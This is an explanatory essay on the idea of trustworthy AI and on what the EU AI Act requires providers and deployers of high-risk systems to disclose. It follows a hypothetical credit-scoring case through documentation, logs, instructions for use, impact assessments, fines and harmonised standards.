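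Ryan's argument is based on betrayal and motive. On an account like Baier's, the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet this condition because it feels nothing about the people who count on it. On a normative account, the trusted party must be someone we can properly blame for a failure, and we can't properly blame a scoring model. Ryan concedes that AI fits the remaining account, which treats trust as a calculation of risk, but says that this account describes reliance and should not be called trust.

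A defender of trust in machines can accept everything Ryan writes about machines and still reject this last step, because it depends on how one defines trust. He has a stronger reason for caution, which is that a maker can more easily escape responsibility if people come to see the machine as what let them down. Some philosophers hold that nobody controls a learning system well enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a company is responsible for a product it chose to release. He thinks it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to disclaim a crash because the car's software made the decision.

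Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise. She defines trust as a relationship between peers and argues that no one can trust AI because people and software are not peers. Her definition is doubtful because patients trust doctors and believers trust God, and neither relationship is between equals.

Bryson argues separately that engineers can build AI so that its owners can account for what it did, with records of who wrote which code, what data they used and how they tested the result. People then do not need to trust the system, because they can know how likely it is to do its task and whom to hold liable if it causes damage. She points out that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although nobody can inspect the brains of the people who run them. She also warns against treating AI systems as legal persons,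 which would let companies use them to avoid liability. If she is right, the records that an auditor or court would want matter more than any assurance that a model deserves trust.

### Can "trustworthy" mean something less?

One reply is that people who speak of trusting a technology mean that they trust the people behind it. Someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse trusts its builders and maintainers. Ryan accepts this kind of trust. Buechner and Tavani had used the auction site eBay to argue that people can trust a network that includes artificial agents. Ryan replies that eBay's users only rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its staff to deal fairly with fraud. Anna could likewise feel betrayed if she learned that the bank knew about the effect of her postcode and did nothing. According to Freiman's summary, the philosophers Rieder, Simon and Wong go further and would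 extend trust only to the democratic and political culture around AI products, which a product label cannot create.

A second reply uses "trust" in a more modest sense. Braun, Bleher and Hummel consider the strict account of trust too narrow, because people also trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions. On this view, a model is trustworthy if people have good grounds to rely on it. This sense fits ordinary speech and is close to how engineers use the term. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that the Guidelines strongly influenced how researchers measure trustworthiness, whatever philosophers thought of the concept, and that computational reliability became an important factor.

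But if policymakers mean only well-grounded reliance, they could say "reliable". *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) makes this point, and adds that "trustworthy" encourages people to see AI as more human than it is. This risk is small with a credit score but greater with a chatbot that talks like a friend.

Conversational systems have also reopened the conceptual question. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a proposal that an artefact is trustworthy if it fulfils the obligations that come with its function. The paper questions whether a tool can have obligations or commitments of the kind that trust requires. But it takes no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person, and it accepts that standards of honesty apply to systems that their makers treat as fit to receive trust, such as Anthropic's Claude. Ryan limited his argument to AI built for specific tasks. It still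 fits Anna's scoring model, but it is less clear whether it extends to every later system.

A third reply defends the label because of what the law attaches to it. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* describes the Act as a system for producing stand-ins for trustworthiness. A high-risk system must carry the CE marking, by which a provider declares that a product conforms to EU law, and regulators oversee the process behind the marking. A buyer can therefore rely on more than the system's past performance. This is the best case for keeping the word, since a provider that applies the marking wrongly can face penalties, while one that calls its product trustworthy in an advertisement may not. The case is stronger for the bank than for Anna, who never sees the marking. A relationship may also need things that no certificate covers. *The European Union's Artificial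 Intelligence Act and trust* (Solaiman, 2025) reports the criticism that the Act concentrates on reducing risk and neglects the relationships that trust in healthcare depends on.

### Trustworthy according to whom?

If the label is only as good as the duties behind it, it matters greatly who decides whether a provider has met them. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, examined the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act with this in mind. They argue that the Commission in effect defined a trustworthy system as one with acceptable risks. The proposal banned systems whose risks were "unacceptable", required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and relied on an assessment before sale to ensure a high level of trustworthiness.

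Laux and colleagues object that acceptability is a value judgement and that the proposal left it mainly to developers, who have the expertise but also want to sell the product. The software company can measure that its model wrongly refuses 4 in every 100 sound borrowers. Engineering skill does not settle whether that rate is acceptable, and Anna may have a view on it. Laux and colleagues also point out that the proposal did not define a role for the people subject to a system's decisions.

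They also object to the timing of the assessment. A system passes or fails before it goes on the market, but they think an institution earns trustworthiness over time, through repeated checks, communication and accountability.

The adopted Act addresses the second objection better than the first. It requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale and gives some affected people a right to an explanation. But under Article 9, the provider runs the process in which the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Every safety law needs some threshold for acceptable risk, but the weakness here is that the people who bear the risk have little say in where it is set.

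### Does transparency raise trust?

The Commission expected openness about AI to increase trust and so speed up its adoption. There is little evidence for this. Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 for work on trust and AI in the public sector and found 541 papers. Only nine were empirical studies of what leads citizens to trust public institutions that use AI, and none of the nine had participants from the EU.

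In one of the nine, Kennedy and colleagues studied how much weight people gave to advice when forecasting geopolitical events and whether offenders would reoffend. The advice came from an algorithm, from humans (some of them experts), or from an expert who had seen an algorithm's output. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to the humans, and more weight to an expert who had used one. The algorithm's transparency made little difference. Its origin mattered more, since participants trusted a prestigious university more than a private company. This fits the view that trust in a system is partly trust in the people behind it.

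Other experiments show that people's responses to AI depend on the setting. Yalcin and colleagues asked US residents about human and algorithmic judges, and measured trust by combining ratings of trustworthiness, lack of bias, fairness and predictability. Participants expected algorithmic judges to be faster and cheaper, but trusted them less and were less willing to bring a case before them. In Japan, Aoki asked people about care plans for nursing-care users. When told that a human remained involved in the decision, more of them preferred a plan prepared with AI to one prepared without it. Telling them why the government was using AI had no clear effect.

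Openness can reduce trust. When the United Kingdom began requiring annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, the reports seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry. Laux and colleagues point out that secrecy would not necessarily have produced more trust. Nor were the reports necessarily a mistake, since readers may have learned something that justified their mistrust.

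Aoki's result on human involvement is more troubling than the weak results on transparency. Laux and colleagues observe that a promise of human involvement may raise trust even if the human has almost no influence on the outcome. A bank could gain Anna's trust by mentioning its loan officer, even if the officer approved whatever the model recommended. A survey would then show higher trust, although the decisions were no better.

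The level of trust is a poor target. In a hypothetical example, one bank's model wrongly refuses 4 in 100 sound borrowers, another's wrongly refuses 12 in 100, and half of all applicants trust each model. An advertising campaign raises trust in both to 80 per cent. If the banks published their error rates instead, trust might rise to 80 per cent for the better model and fall to 20 per cent for the worse one. Average trust would still be 50 per cent, but more applicants would have good reason to trust or distrust each model and could choose a bank accordingly.

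Distrust can also be warranted. People whose community has long suffered discrimination may reasonably doubt a certificate that satisfies everyone else. Unwarranted trust in AI can harm them further, because discrimination by an algorithm provokes less outrage than discrimination by a person, according to research that Laux and colleagues cite.

Most applicants cannot judge an error rate, let alone test a model. They can sometimes judge whether experts behave well, for instance by accepting outside review, but beyond that they need impartial intermediaries to examine the evidence for them. For Laux and colleagues, someone must actually hold a developer or a public body to account, not just be able to. Anna's trust in her bank is well placed only if an auditor or an authority examines the file on the model and would act on a bad result.

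## What must providers and deployers of high-risk systems disclose?

An auditor or authority would examine the technical documentation required by Article 11 of the AI Act. The software company must write it before selling the scoring system and keep it up to date. The bank receives a shorter document, the instructions for use, and Anna receives a notice that could be a single sentence.

In the example below, the software company first sells its credit-scoring model after 2 December 2027, when these duties begin for such models, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.

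### The file for the authorities

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimises for, where the training data came from, and how the provider selected and cleaned it. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible, and must cover possible discriminatory effects.

The company must also record any trade-offs it made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. If it chose several hundred decision trees over a logistic regression because they were slightly more accurate, even though they were harder to read, the reason belongs in this file. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring developers to say whether they looked for the simplest model possible, a question the expert group dropped in 2020.

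The company keeps the file for ten years and hands it over only when an authority makes a reasoned request. It does not publish the file. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter for data protection officers, market surveillance authorities can also obtain data sets and, in certain cases, source code, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. The chapter adds that a thorough file can mislead if it describes an older version of the system.

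The Omnibus extended the simplified form, which small and medium-sized companies could already use, to slightly larger companies called small mid-caps. It also changed how public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, get the documentation. In the amended text on EUR-Lex, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body that suspected ethnic discrimination in lending could get the software company's test reports this way, but Anna could not.

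### The logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify risky situations, monitor the system after sale and check how it works in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their face or other biometrics, the Act lists the minimum that must be logged, including the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. It has no such list for credit scoring, so the provider decides what to log.

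A sensible log entry for Anna would contain the time, the model version, the facts the officer entered and the score. An engineer could use the entry to recompute the score, and an investigator could see that the model had received a default of 1,900 euros, but the entry would not show how much the default affected the score.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The European Commission's online copy of these duties, *Article 26*, adds that banks keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. This may help borrowers, because someone who discovers a false default on their record a year after being refused a loan would be too late if the bank had kept the logs for only six months.

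### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 governs the information providers give deployers. Providers must design and develop a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. A system is transparent enough when the deployer can do both, so the amount of transparency required depends on the system and the deployer. Under Recital 72, providers should take into account what their deployers can be expected to know.

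Legally, the deployer is the bank, not the loan officer. A statistician in the bank's risk department might easily interpret a score that the officer dealing with Anna could not. Article 13 does not specify whether the statistician's understanding would be enough, although Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

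The system must come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that the deployer can understand. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the online edition of the text in force, gives their minimum contents. Some items are unconditional and others carry a qualifier:

| Required content | Qualifier |
|---|---|
| Identity and contact details of the provider | None |
| The same for its authorised representative | "where applicable" |
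| Intended purpose | None |
| Accuracy (with its metrics), robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | None |
| Circumstances of use that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | None |
| The system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | "when appropriate" |
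| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the data sets used | "when appropriate" |
| Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "where applicable" |
| Changes that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment | "if any" |
| Human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | None |
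| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | None |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | "where relevant" |

"Where applicable" seems to depend on a fact. The instructions must describe the scoring system's ability to list the factors behind a score only if it has that ability. "When appropriate" calls for a judgement, which the provider makes first. A company whose model performs badly for young applicants might decide that figures by age are not appropriate. Keeping them from the authorities would be harder, because Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. This requirement is qualified only by the general condition that the annex's contents apply "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

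The qualifier "where applicable" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Every high-risk system must enable deployers to interpret its output, yet the instructions must contain information for that purpose only where applicable. Perhaps the drafters had in mind systems whose output needs no explanation, such as a program that sorts applications into "complete" and "incomplete". Deployers would need more information to interpret a credit score between 0 and 1.

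### How the wording changed after 2021

The central sentence of Article 13 is almost the same as in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The main difference is that "deployer" replaced "user" as the term for the bank's role.

The list of contents changed more. The proposal did not mention explaining an output. The legislature added items on explanatory capabilities, information for interpreting outputs, logs and accuracy metrics. But it also added "when appropriate" to the proposal's requirement for performance figures on the persons or groups on whom the system would be used. The bank is therefore entitled to a description of explanatory features, which its system may not have, but no longer has an unconditional right to those performance figures, which every provider can produce by testing.

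In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a much stricter article, with two duties that the final text does not contain. Providers would have had to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make the system's output interpretable. Deployers would have had to understand the system well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected.

### Does Article 13 require an explainable model?

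Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a provider can satisfy Article 13 with good documentation alone, largely because they understand the word "interpret" differently. Suppose Anna's score is 0.22. In one sense, an officer can interpret the score if they know that about 22 in 100 applicants with this score default, and that the model is less reliable for people with short credit histories. In another sense, the officer also needs to know why Anna got 0.22 and not 0.05.

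Panigutti and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the European Commission, defended the less demanding reading in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. They argued that the proposed Act neither required explainable-AI techniques, which have technical limitations, nor banned black-box systems. In their view, it addressed opacity through human oversight and transparency, including documentation.

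The final text supports this reading more than the proposal did. It requires the instructions to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", a qualifier that would be unnecessary if every system had to have that ability. Parliament's stricter version shows that the legislature could have written such a duty, but it did not adopt one. Article 13 also ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, which include following the instructions, arranging oversight and monitoring the system. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it is harder to argue that Article 13 must equip the bank to give Anna one.

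The text also supports the opposing reading, that a good manual is not always enough. Article 13 has one paragraph on how providers design the system and a separate one on the instructions. If a good manual always sufficed, the design duty would add nothing, and courts usually avoid readings that make a provision redundant. The article refers to interpreting "a system's output", which could mean each score and not just scores in general. The instructions must also cover the technical measures "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs, without the qualifier "where applicable", which suggests that every system has some. Annex IV requires the provider to assess which of these measures are needed. The European Commission writes, in a non-binding summary of the article, that deployers should be able to "understand" outputs, a more demanding word than "interpret".

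*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can generally also satisfy the requirement that deployers be able to interpret its output. Providers could build on model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model, and add information about risks and about how the rest of the system processes the model's results. But an analysis of a particular field, such as lending, might show that it needs interpretable models or post-hoc explanations. Schnurr wants guidelines or standards to settle this field by field, after weighing what the techniques can do and how much they reduce accuracy.

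He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project or contributed to it, though the conclusions are his own. His position suits companies that sell complex models, but it also fits the text of the Act, which covers uses ranging from exam grading to border control. A single rule on model type would be hard to justify across all of them.

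Article 13 seems to require more than a manual, though it probably does not force the software company to replace its ensemble with an interpretable model. If trained loan officers regularly misread the scores, the company has not designed a system whose output they can interpret, however complete its instructions are. Article 13 leaves open whether the officers must also see reasons for each score. The case for requiring reasons is stronger in lending than in many other fields, because the officer has to decide about one person and can check facts such as a reported default.

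There is no agreed way to check compliance with these disclosure duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) finds that organisations often struggle to turn the Act's legal duties into checks they can apply consistently. It separates controls, which examine documents and procedures, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. A control for Article 13 would confirm that the instructions contain every required item. A test might give 50 loan officers 20 scored applications each and count how often they misjudge what a score means. A provider's instructions could pass the control even if the officers often misjudged the scores. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and technical standards are also supposed to fill the gap.

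### Instructions for Anna's scoring model

On the less demanding reading, the instructions for the model that scored Anna might look like this in outline, with invented figures:

- Purpose: to estimate the probability that an applicant for a consumer loan of 1,000 to 30,000 euros will default within two years. The system is not for mortgages or business loans.
- Output: a number between 0 and 1. Of the test borrowers with scores near 0.20, about 20 in 100 defaulted.
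- Accuracy: in a test on 40,000 past loans, the model gave the higher score to the defaulter in 81 of every 100 random pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid. At a cut-off of 0.15, it marked as poor risks 30 of every 100 defaulters and 4 of every 100 borrowers who repaid.
- Limits: accuracy may fall when unemployment or interest rates change quickly. The company knows how loans turned out only for people who received one, so the model may be less accurate for applicants whom lenders used to refuse.
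- Risks to fundamental rights: the model uses postcode, which may correlate with ethnic origin. The company has not measured error rates by origin.
- Explanations: the system does not give reasons for individual scores.
- Input data: payslips no more than three months old, and credit register entries no more than 30 days old.
- Oversight: an officer should review every score between 0.12 and 0.25 and every applicant with less than two years of credit history. The officer can override the score and must record why.
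- Logs and maintenance: the system stores the inputs, score and model version for each application. The bank should compare predictions with actual defaults every three months.

The company also considers it appropriate to give error rates for some groups, at the same cut-off of 0.15:

| Group | Share of borrowers who repaid | Wrongly marked as poor risks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 4% |
| Credit history under two years | 10% | 13% |
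| Credit history of two years or more | 90% | 3% |
| Under 30 years old | 20% | 8% |
| 30 years old or over | 80% | 3% |

These instructions would help the loan officer interpret Anna's score of 0.22. The officer would know that it means a 22 per cent risk, not her rank among applicants, and that it falls in the range that calls for a review. If Anna had only eighteen months of credit history, the officer would know that the model wrongly flags borrowers like her more than four times as often as others. The officer would also know to check the date of the credit register entry.

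The accuracy figures are correct, but they don't show how many of the applicants marked as poor risks would have repaid. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applicants would default and the other 950 would repay. The model marks as poor risks 30 per cent of the defaulters, which is 15 people, and 4 per cent of the others, which is 38. So 38 of the 53 people it marks, or 72 per cent, would have repaid. A lender may still have good reason to refuse them, since more than a quarter of the group would default. But an officer who remembers only "4 per cent" could believe that nearly everyone the model marks is a bad borrower. Article 13 requires accuracy metrics without specifying which ones, so the company can choose those that make its model look better.

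The figures also depend on the cut-off. If the bank refuses everyone above 0.10, it will turn away more people who would have repaid, and the error rates in the instructions will be too low for its own applicants.

The officer would learn nothing specific to Anna from the instructions, because the company wrote them before she applied and they are the same for every applicant. They don't show that a default in the credit register raised her score, let alone that the default belongs to somebody else. The officer would know that the model uses postcode, but not whether it hurt Anna. The company never measured error rates by ethnic origin, so nobody at the bank could find out from the instructions how serious the problem is. During the review, the officer would have to guess how the information in Anna's file led to her score.

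The bank must also monitor the system and inform the provider of relevant problems. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and alert the market surveillance authority. Schnurr recommends that providers add what they learn from such reports to the instructions for all their customers. If another bank found that the model treated one district unfairly, Anna's loan officer would then hear of it.

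### What the bank must tell workers and applicants

Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the use of a high-risk AI system. A bank using such a system could comply by adding one sentence to its application form: "We use a high-risk AI system to help assess your application." Under Recital 93, which is not binding, the bank should also state the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

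The duty covers systems that only assist a decision, so the loan officer's involvement does not release the bank from it. But the article does not specify when deployers must give notice. If Anna learned about the system from her refusal letter, she could no longer choose a lender that does not use one. A separate data protection directive applies to police systems and lets Member States delay or withhold information to protect an investigation.

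Employers have a stricter deadline, since Article 26(7) requires them to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they start using a high-risk system at the workplace. The loan officer, who only works with the scoring model, is probably not "subject to" it, but would be subject to a system that rated officers by how often they overrode the model, if the bank bought one.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

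Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This requirement applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most Annex III uses, and to any deployer that uses such a system to score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It therefore covers Anna's bank, even though the bank is a private company.

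The bank must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also identify the groups the system may affect and the specific harms they face, and explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how applicants can complain. When it identifies the harms, it must take account of what the provider disclosed under Article 13. A gap in the instructions, such as the missing error rates by ethnic origin, can therefore leave the same gap in the assessment unless the bank does its own testing.

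The AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, has to supply a questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Mantelero (2024) proposed key elements for a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The European Commission announced an official draft, to which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed, on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it. Since the Omnibus, they can refer to their data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it, which saves work but may encourage them to treat discrimination or access to services as a matter of data protection.

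A separate Commission method for EU-funded researchers shows how such an assessment can avoid hiding serious harms. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. A lender using it could not offset a severe risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy.

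The bank reports the results to the market surveillance authority. It does not have to publish them or send them to applicants, so Anna may never learn which harms the bank expected.

### The public database

Article 71 provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, and the public will be able to search most of it. Article 49 (*EU AI Act*) requires providers of most Annex III systems to register themselves and their systems before sale. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

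The public entry is more useful than the notice Anna gets. Under Annex VIII, it includes the system's purpose, a short description of its input data and operating logic, and the electronic instructions for use. Anna could therefore read the same instructions as her loan officer, including the error rates for people with short credit histories and the warning about postcode.

A borrower can read a high-risk system's instructions in the EU database, but she needs to know the product's name to find them. The AI Act does not require the bank to include the name in its notice, or anyone else to tell her. The database also does not list which banks use a system, because only deployers that are public authorities must register their use. Someone refused a public benefit could look up the agency there and find the system it uses, along with a summary of its fundamental rights assessment.

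Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption must also register. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in the Omnibus, but Parliament and the Council both restored it in their negotiating positions, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. On the shortened form, a provider must still state which condition for the exemption it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the Member States where it sells the system. Outsiders can therefore see that a company considers its hiring tool a "narrow procedural task", but they cannot see the company's reasons for that view.

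The Omnibus delayed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems, but not the section containing the registration requirement in Article 49, which has formally applied since August 2026. Until the definition also applies, it is unclear which systems a provider would have to register.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 applies whatever the level of risk. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Deployers have to disclose deepfakes, some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Generators already on the market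 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. The other duties were not deferred, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

If Anna asks about her loan in a chat window on the bank's website, Article 50 entitles her to know that a machine is answering, but not how the chatbot works or whether its answers are right. Article 50 does not cover the scoring model, because the model does not interact with her and creates no content for her to see. The bank could label its chatbot correctly today and disclose nothing about the model that rejected her application until December 2027.

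### Fines

A provider that breaches its duties on high-risk systems, including those in Articles 11 to 13, risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook* gives the same ceiling for deployers that breach Article 26, and the ceiling also applies to breaches of Article 50. For a bank with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum would be 60 million euros. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent of turnover.

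Article 27 is not on the list of provisions that carry the 15-million-euro ceiling for fines. If Anna's bank skipped its fundamental rights assessment, the penalty would depend on national law, which must provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive ones for any breach of the Act. The Omnibus changed this only for systems that the AI Office supervises itself, mainly those built on a provider's own general-purpose model or integrated into a very large online platform. For those systems, the amended text on EUR-Lex allows the Office to impose fines up to the same ceiling for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)".

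## Who decides whether a system is transparent enough?

To fine the software company for breaching Article 13, an authority must first decide that the scoring system is not "sufficiently transparent". The AI Act gives no measure of transparency, so the company cannot tell before the sale whether a good manual is enough.

European product law usually fills such gaps with technical standards. Since 1985, legislators have written the essential requirements into the law and left the technical details to standards bodies. A law might require that a machine not injure its operator, and a standard would specify how wide the openings in its guard may be.

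Transparency has no agreed measure comparable to the width of a gap. Suppose the drafters of a standard were choosing between two clauses. The first, a user test, would require 45 of 50 trained loan officers to state correctly what a sample score means. The second, a reasons clause, would require the system to show, with every score, the inputs that affected it most. An inspector could check either one. With a good manual, the software company's ensemble might pass the user test but not meet the reasons clause. Whoever chooses between such clauses therefore largely settles the dispute over what "interpret" means in Article 13.

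### How a standard gets its legal effect

The European Commission begins by sending a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations. For high-risk AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, some outside the EU. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The request covers quality management, conformity assessment and the requirements in Articles 10 to 15, which include logging, transparency and human oversight.

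Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts in working groups. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the Act to the experts and point out problems early, but they do not draft and cannot vote.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The national bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the draft quality management standard, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Partner organisations such as Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, could also comment, and other interested parties could do so through their national body. Normally the committee then revises the draft and the national bodies hold a formal vote.

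After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission assesses whether it meets the request and the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Providers who follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity only after this citation. An authority could still argue that a particular system was too opaque, but it would have to explain why following the standard had not been enough. The European Parliament or a Member State can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

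### The record since 2023

The European Commission sent its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. To save time, they decided that October to skip the formal vote on any draft that won enough support at the enquiry and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

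The quality management draft did not win enough support, either by the number of national members in favour or by the share of population they represented, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A later formal vote closed in June 2026. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the published standard as the first to support the AI Act. It has been in force as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

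EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures and clear responsibilities for complying with the Act. If the software company follows the standard, its procedures are presumed to be adequate, but its scoring system is not presumed to be transparent. Loan officers could still misread instructions that the company approved through an excellent procedure.

The standard that should cover transparency is the draft prEN 18229, which JTC 21 has rearranged at least twice. In February 2026 its first part still covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. In March the Serbian standards institute (ISS) listed transparency and human oversight as a separate part 3 in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, in that order.

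The logging part went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The German enquiry on human oversight ran until 7 October. Part 2, on transparency, is still under development, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives no enquiry date for it.

### Will the standard require explanations?

According to its published scope, part 2 contains "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems" and is not specific to any sector. The scope does not mention explainability, but this proves little because the scope of the logging part is just as short. Since part 2 must cover uses in many sectors, its drafters may prefer to prescribe a method for deciding what information to provide.

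The logging part takes roughly this approach. Its contents page, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings on identifying the events to log and continually reassessing that choice. Only remote biometric identification systems get their own chapter. The software company would still decide what to log about Anna's application, but it would have to follow a set method. None of the headings concerns reasons for an output.

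A related international standard, ISO/IEC 12792, classifies the kinds of information that different people may need about an AI system, according to DIN's *Information technology*. A provider can use such a classification as a reminder to mention its training data, but not to determine how much a loan officer needs to know about a single score.

The Commission's criteria for reviewing standards make the drafters' task harder. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should apply to the product's design and properties, not to a company's competence or resources. Tests should be reproducible. These criteria are easier to meet in a standard for machine guards than in one for Article 13, because whether a loan officer can interpret a score depends partly on the loan officer.

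Another criterion is that a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is difficult to see how a transparency standard could meet this criterion. If JTC 21 adopted the user test, it would be treating a score as interpretable once officers know what the number means, and if it adopted the reasons clause, it would be choosing the more demanding reading. A standard that avoided both would leave the software company no clearer about what the legal requirement means.

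### Who checks the finished system

Under Article 43, the software company, like most providers of Annex III systems, assesses its own system by following a procedure in Annex VI. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and uses the technical documentation to check the system against the Act's requirements, including Article 13. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, without any outside body examining the system.

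Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers can choose to assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor authorised under the Act, must examine the system. AI in products covered by Annex I generally goes through the assessment that the product law already requires.

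The missing standards therefore affect providers differently. A company selling facial recognition has to convince an outside assessor that its system is "sufficiently transparent", while a company selling credit scores can decide for itself what that phrase means, although an authority may later disagree.

Under Article 74, the market surveillance authority can demand full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. It can get the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements and has exhausted the tests and audits it can carry out with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. For systems used by banks, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. If the system does not comply, the authority can order the company to correct it or take it off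 the market.

The condition on source code may matter less than it seems. The code of Anna's model would show how it adds up several hundred decision trees, which the documentation should already describe. The supervisor could better check whether postcode works against applicants of a certain origin by running the model on many test applications. It would also have to test whether loan officers can interpret the scores, because no document from the company can replace such a test.

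The supervisor also needs a reason to look at this system before others. Anyone who believes that a company has breached the Act can complain, but Anna's refusal letter gives her no grounds to suspect a problem with the manual.

### Should private bodies settle questions about rights?

In a 2021 analysis of the Commission's proposal, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, raised a similar objection with the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. It argued that the Commission therefore has to ensure that the people who write the standards work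 openly.

JTC 21's internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs the expert. A code of conduct bars participants from attributing information that isn't in the minutes to others without their consent, and the minutes are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes published.

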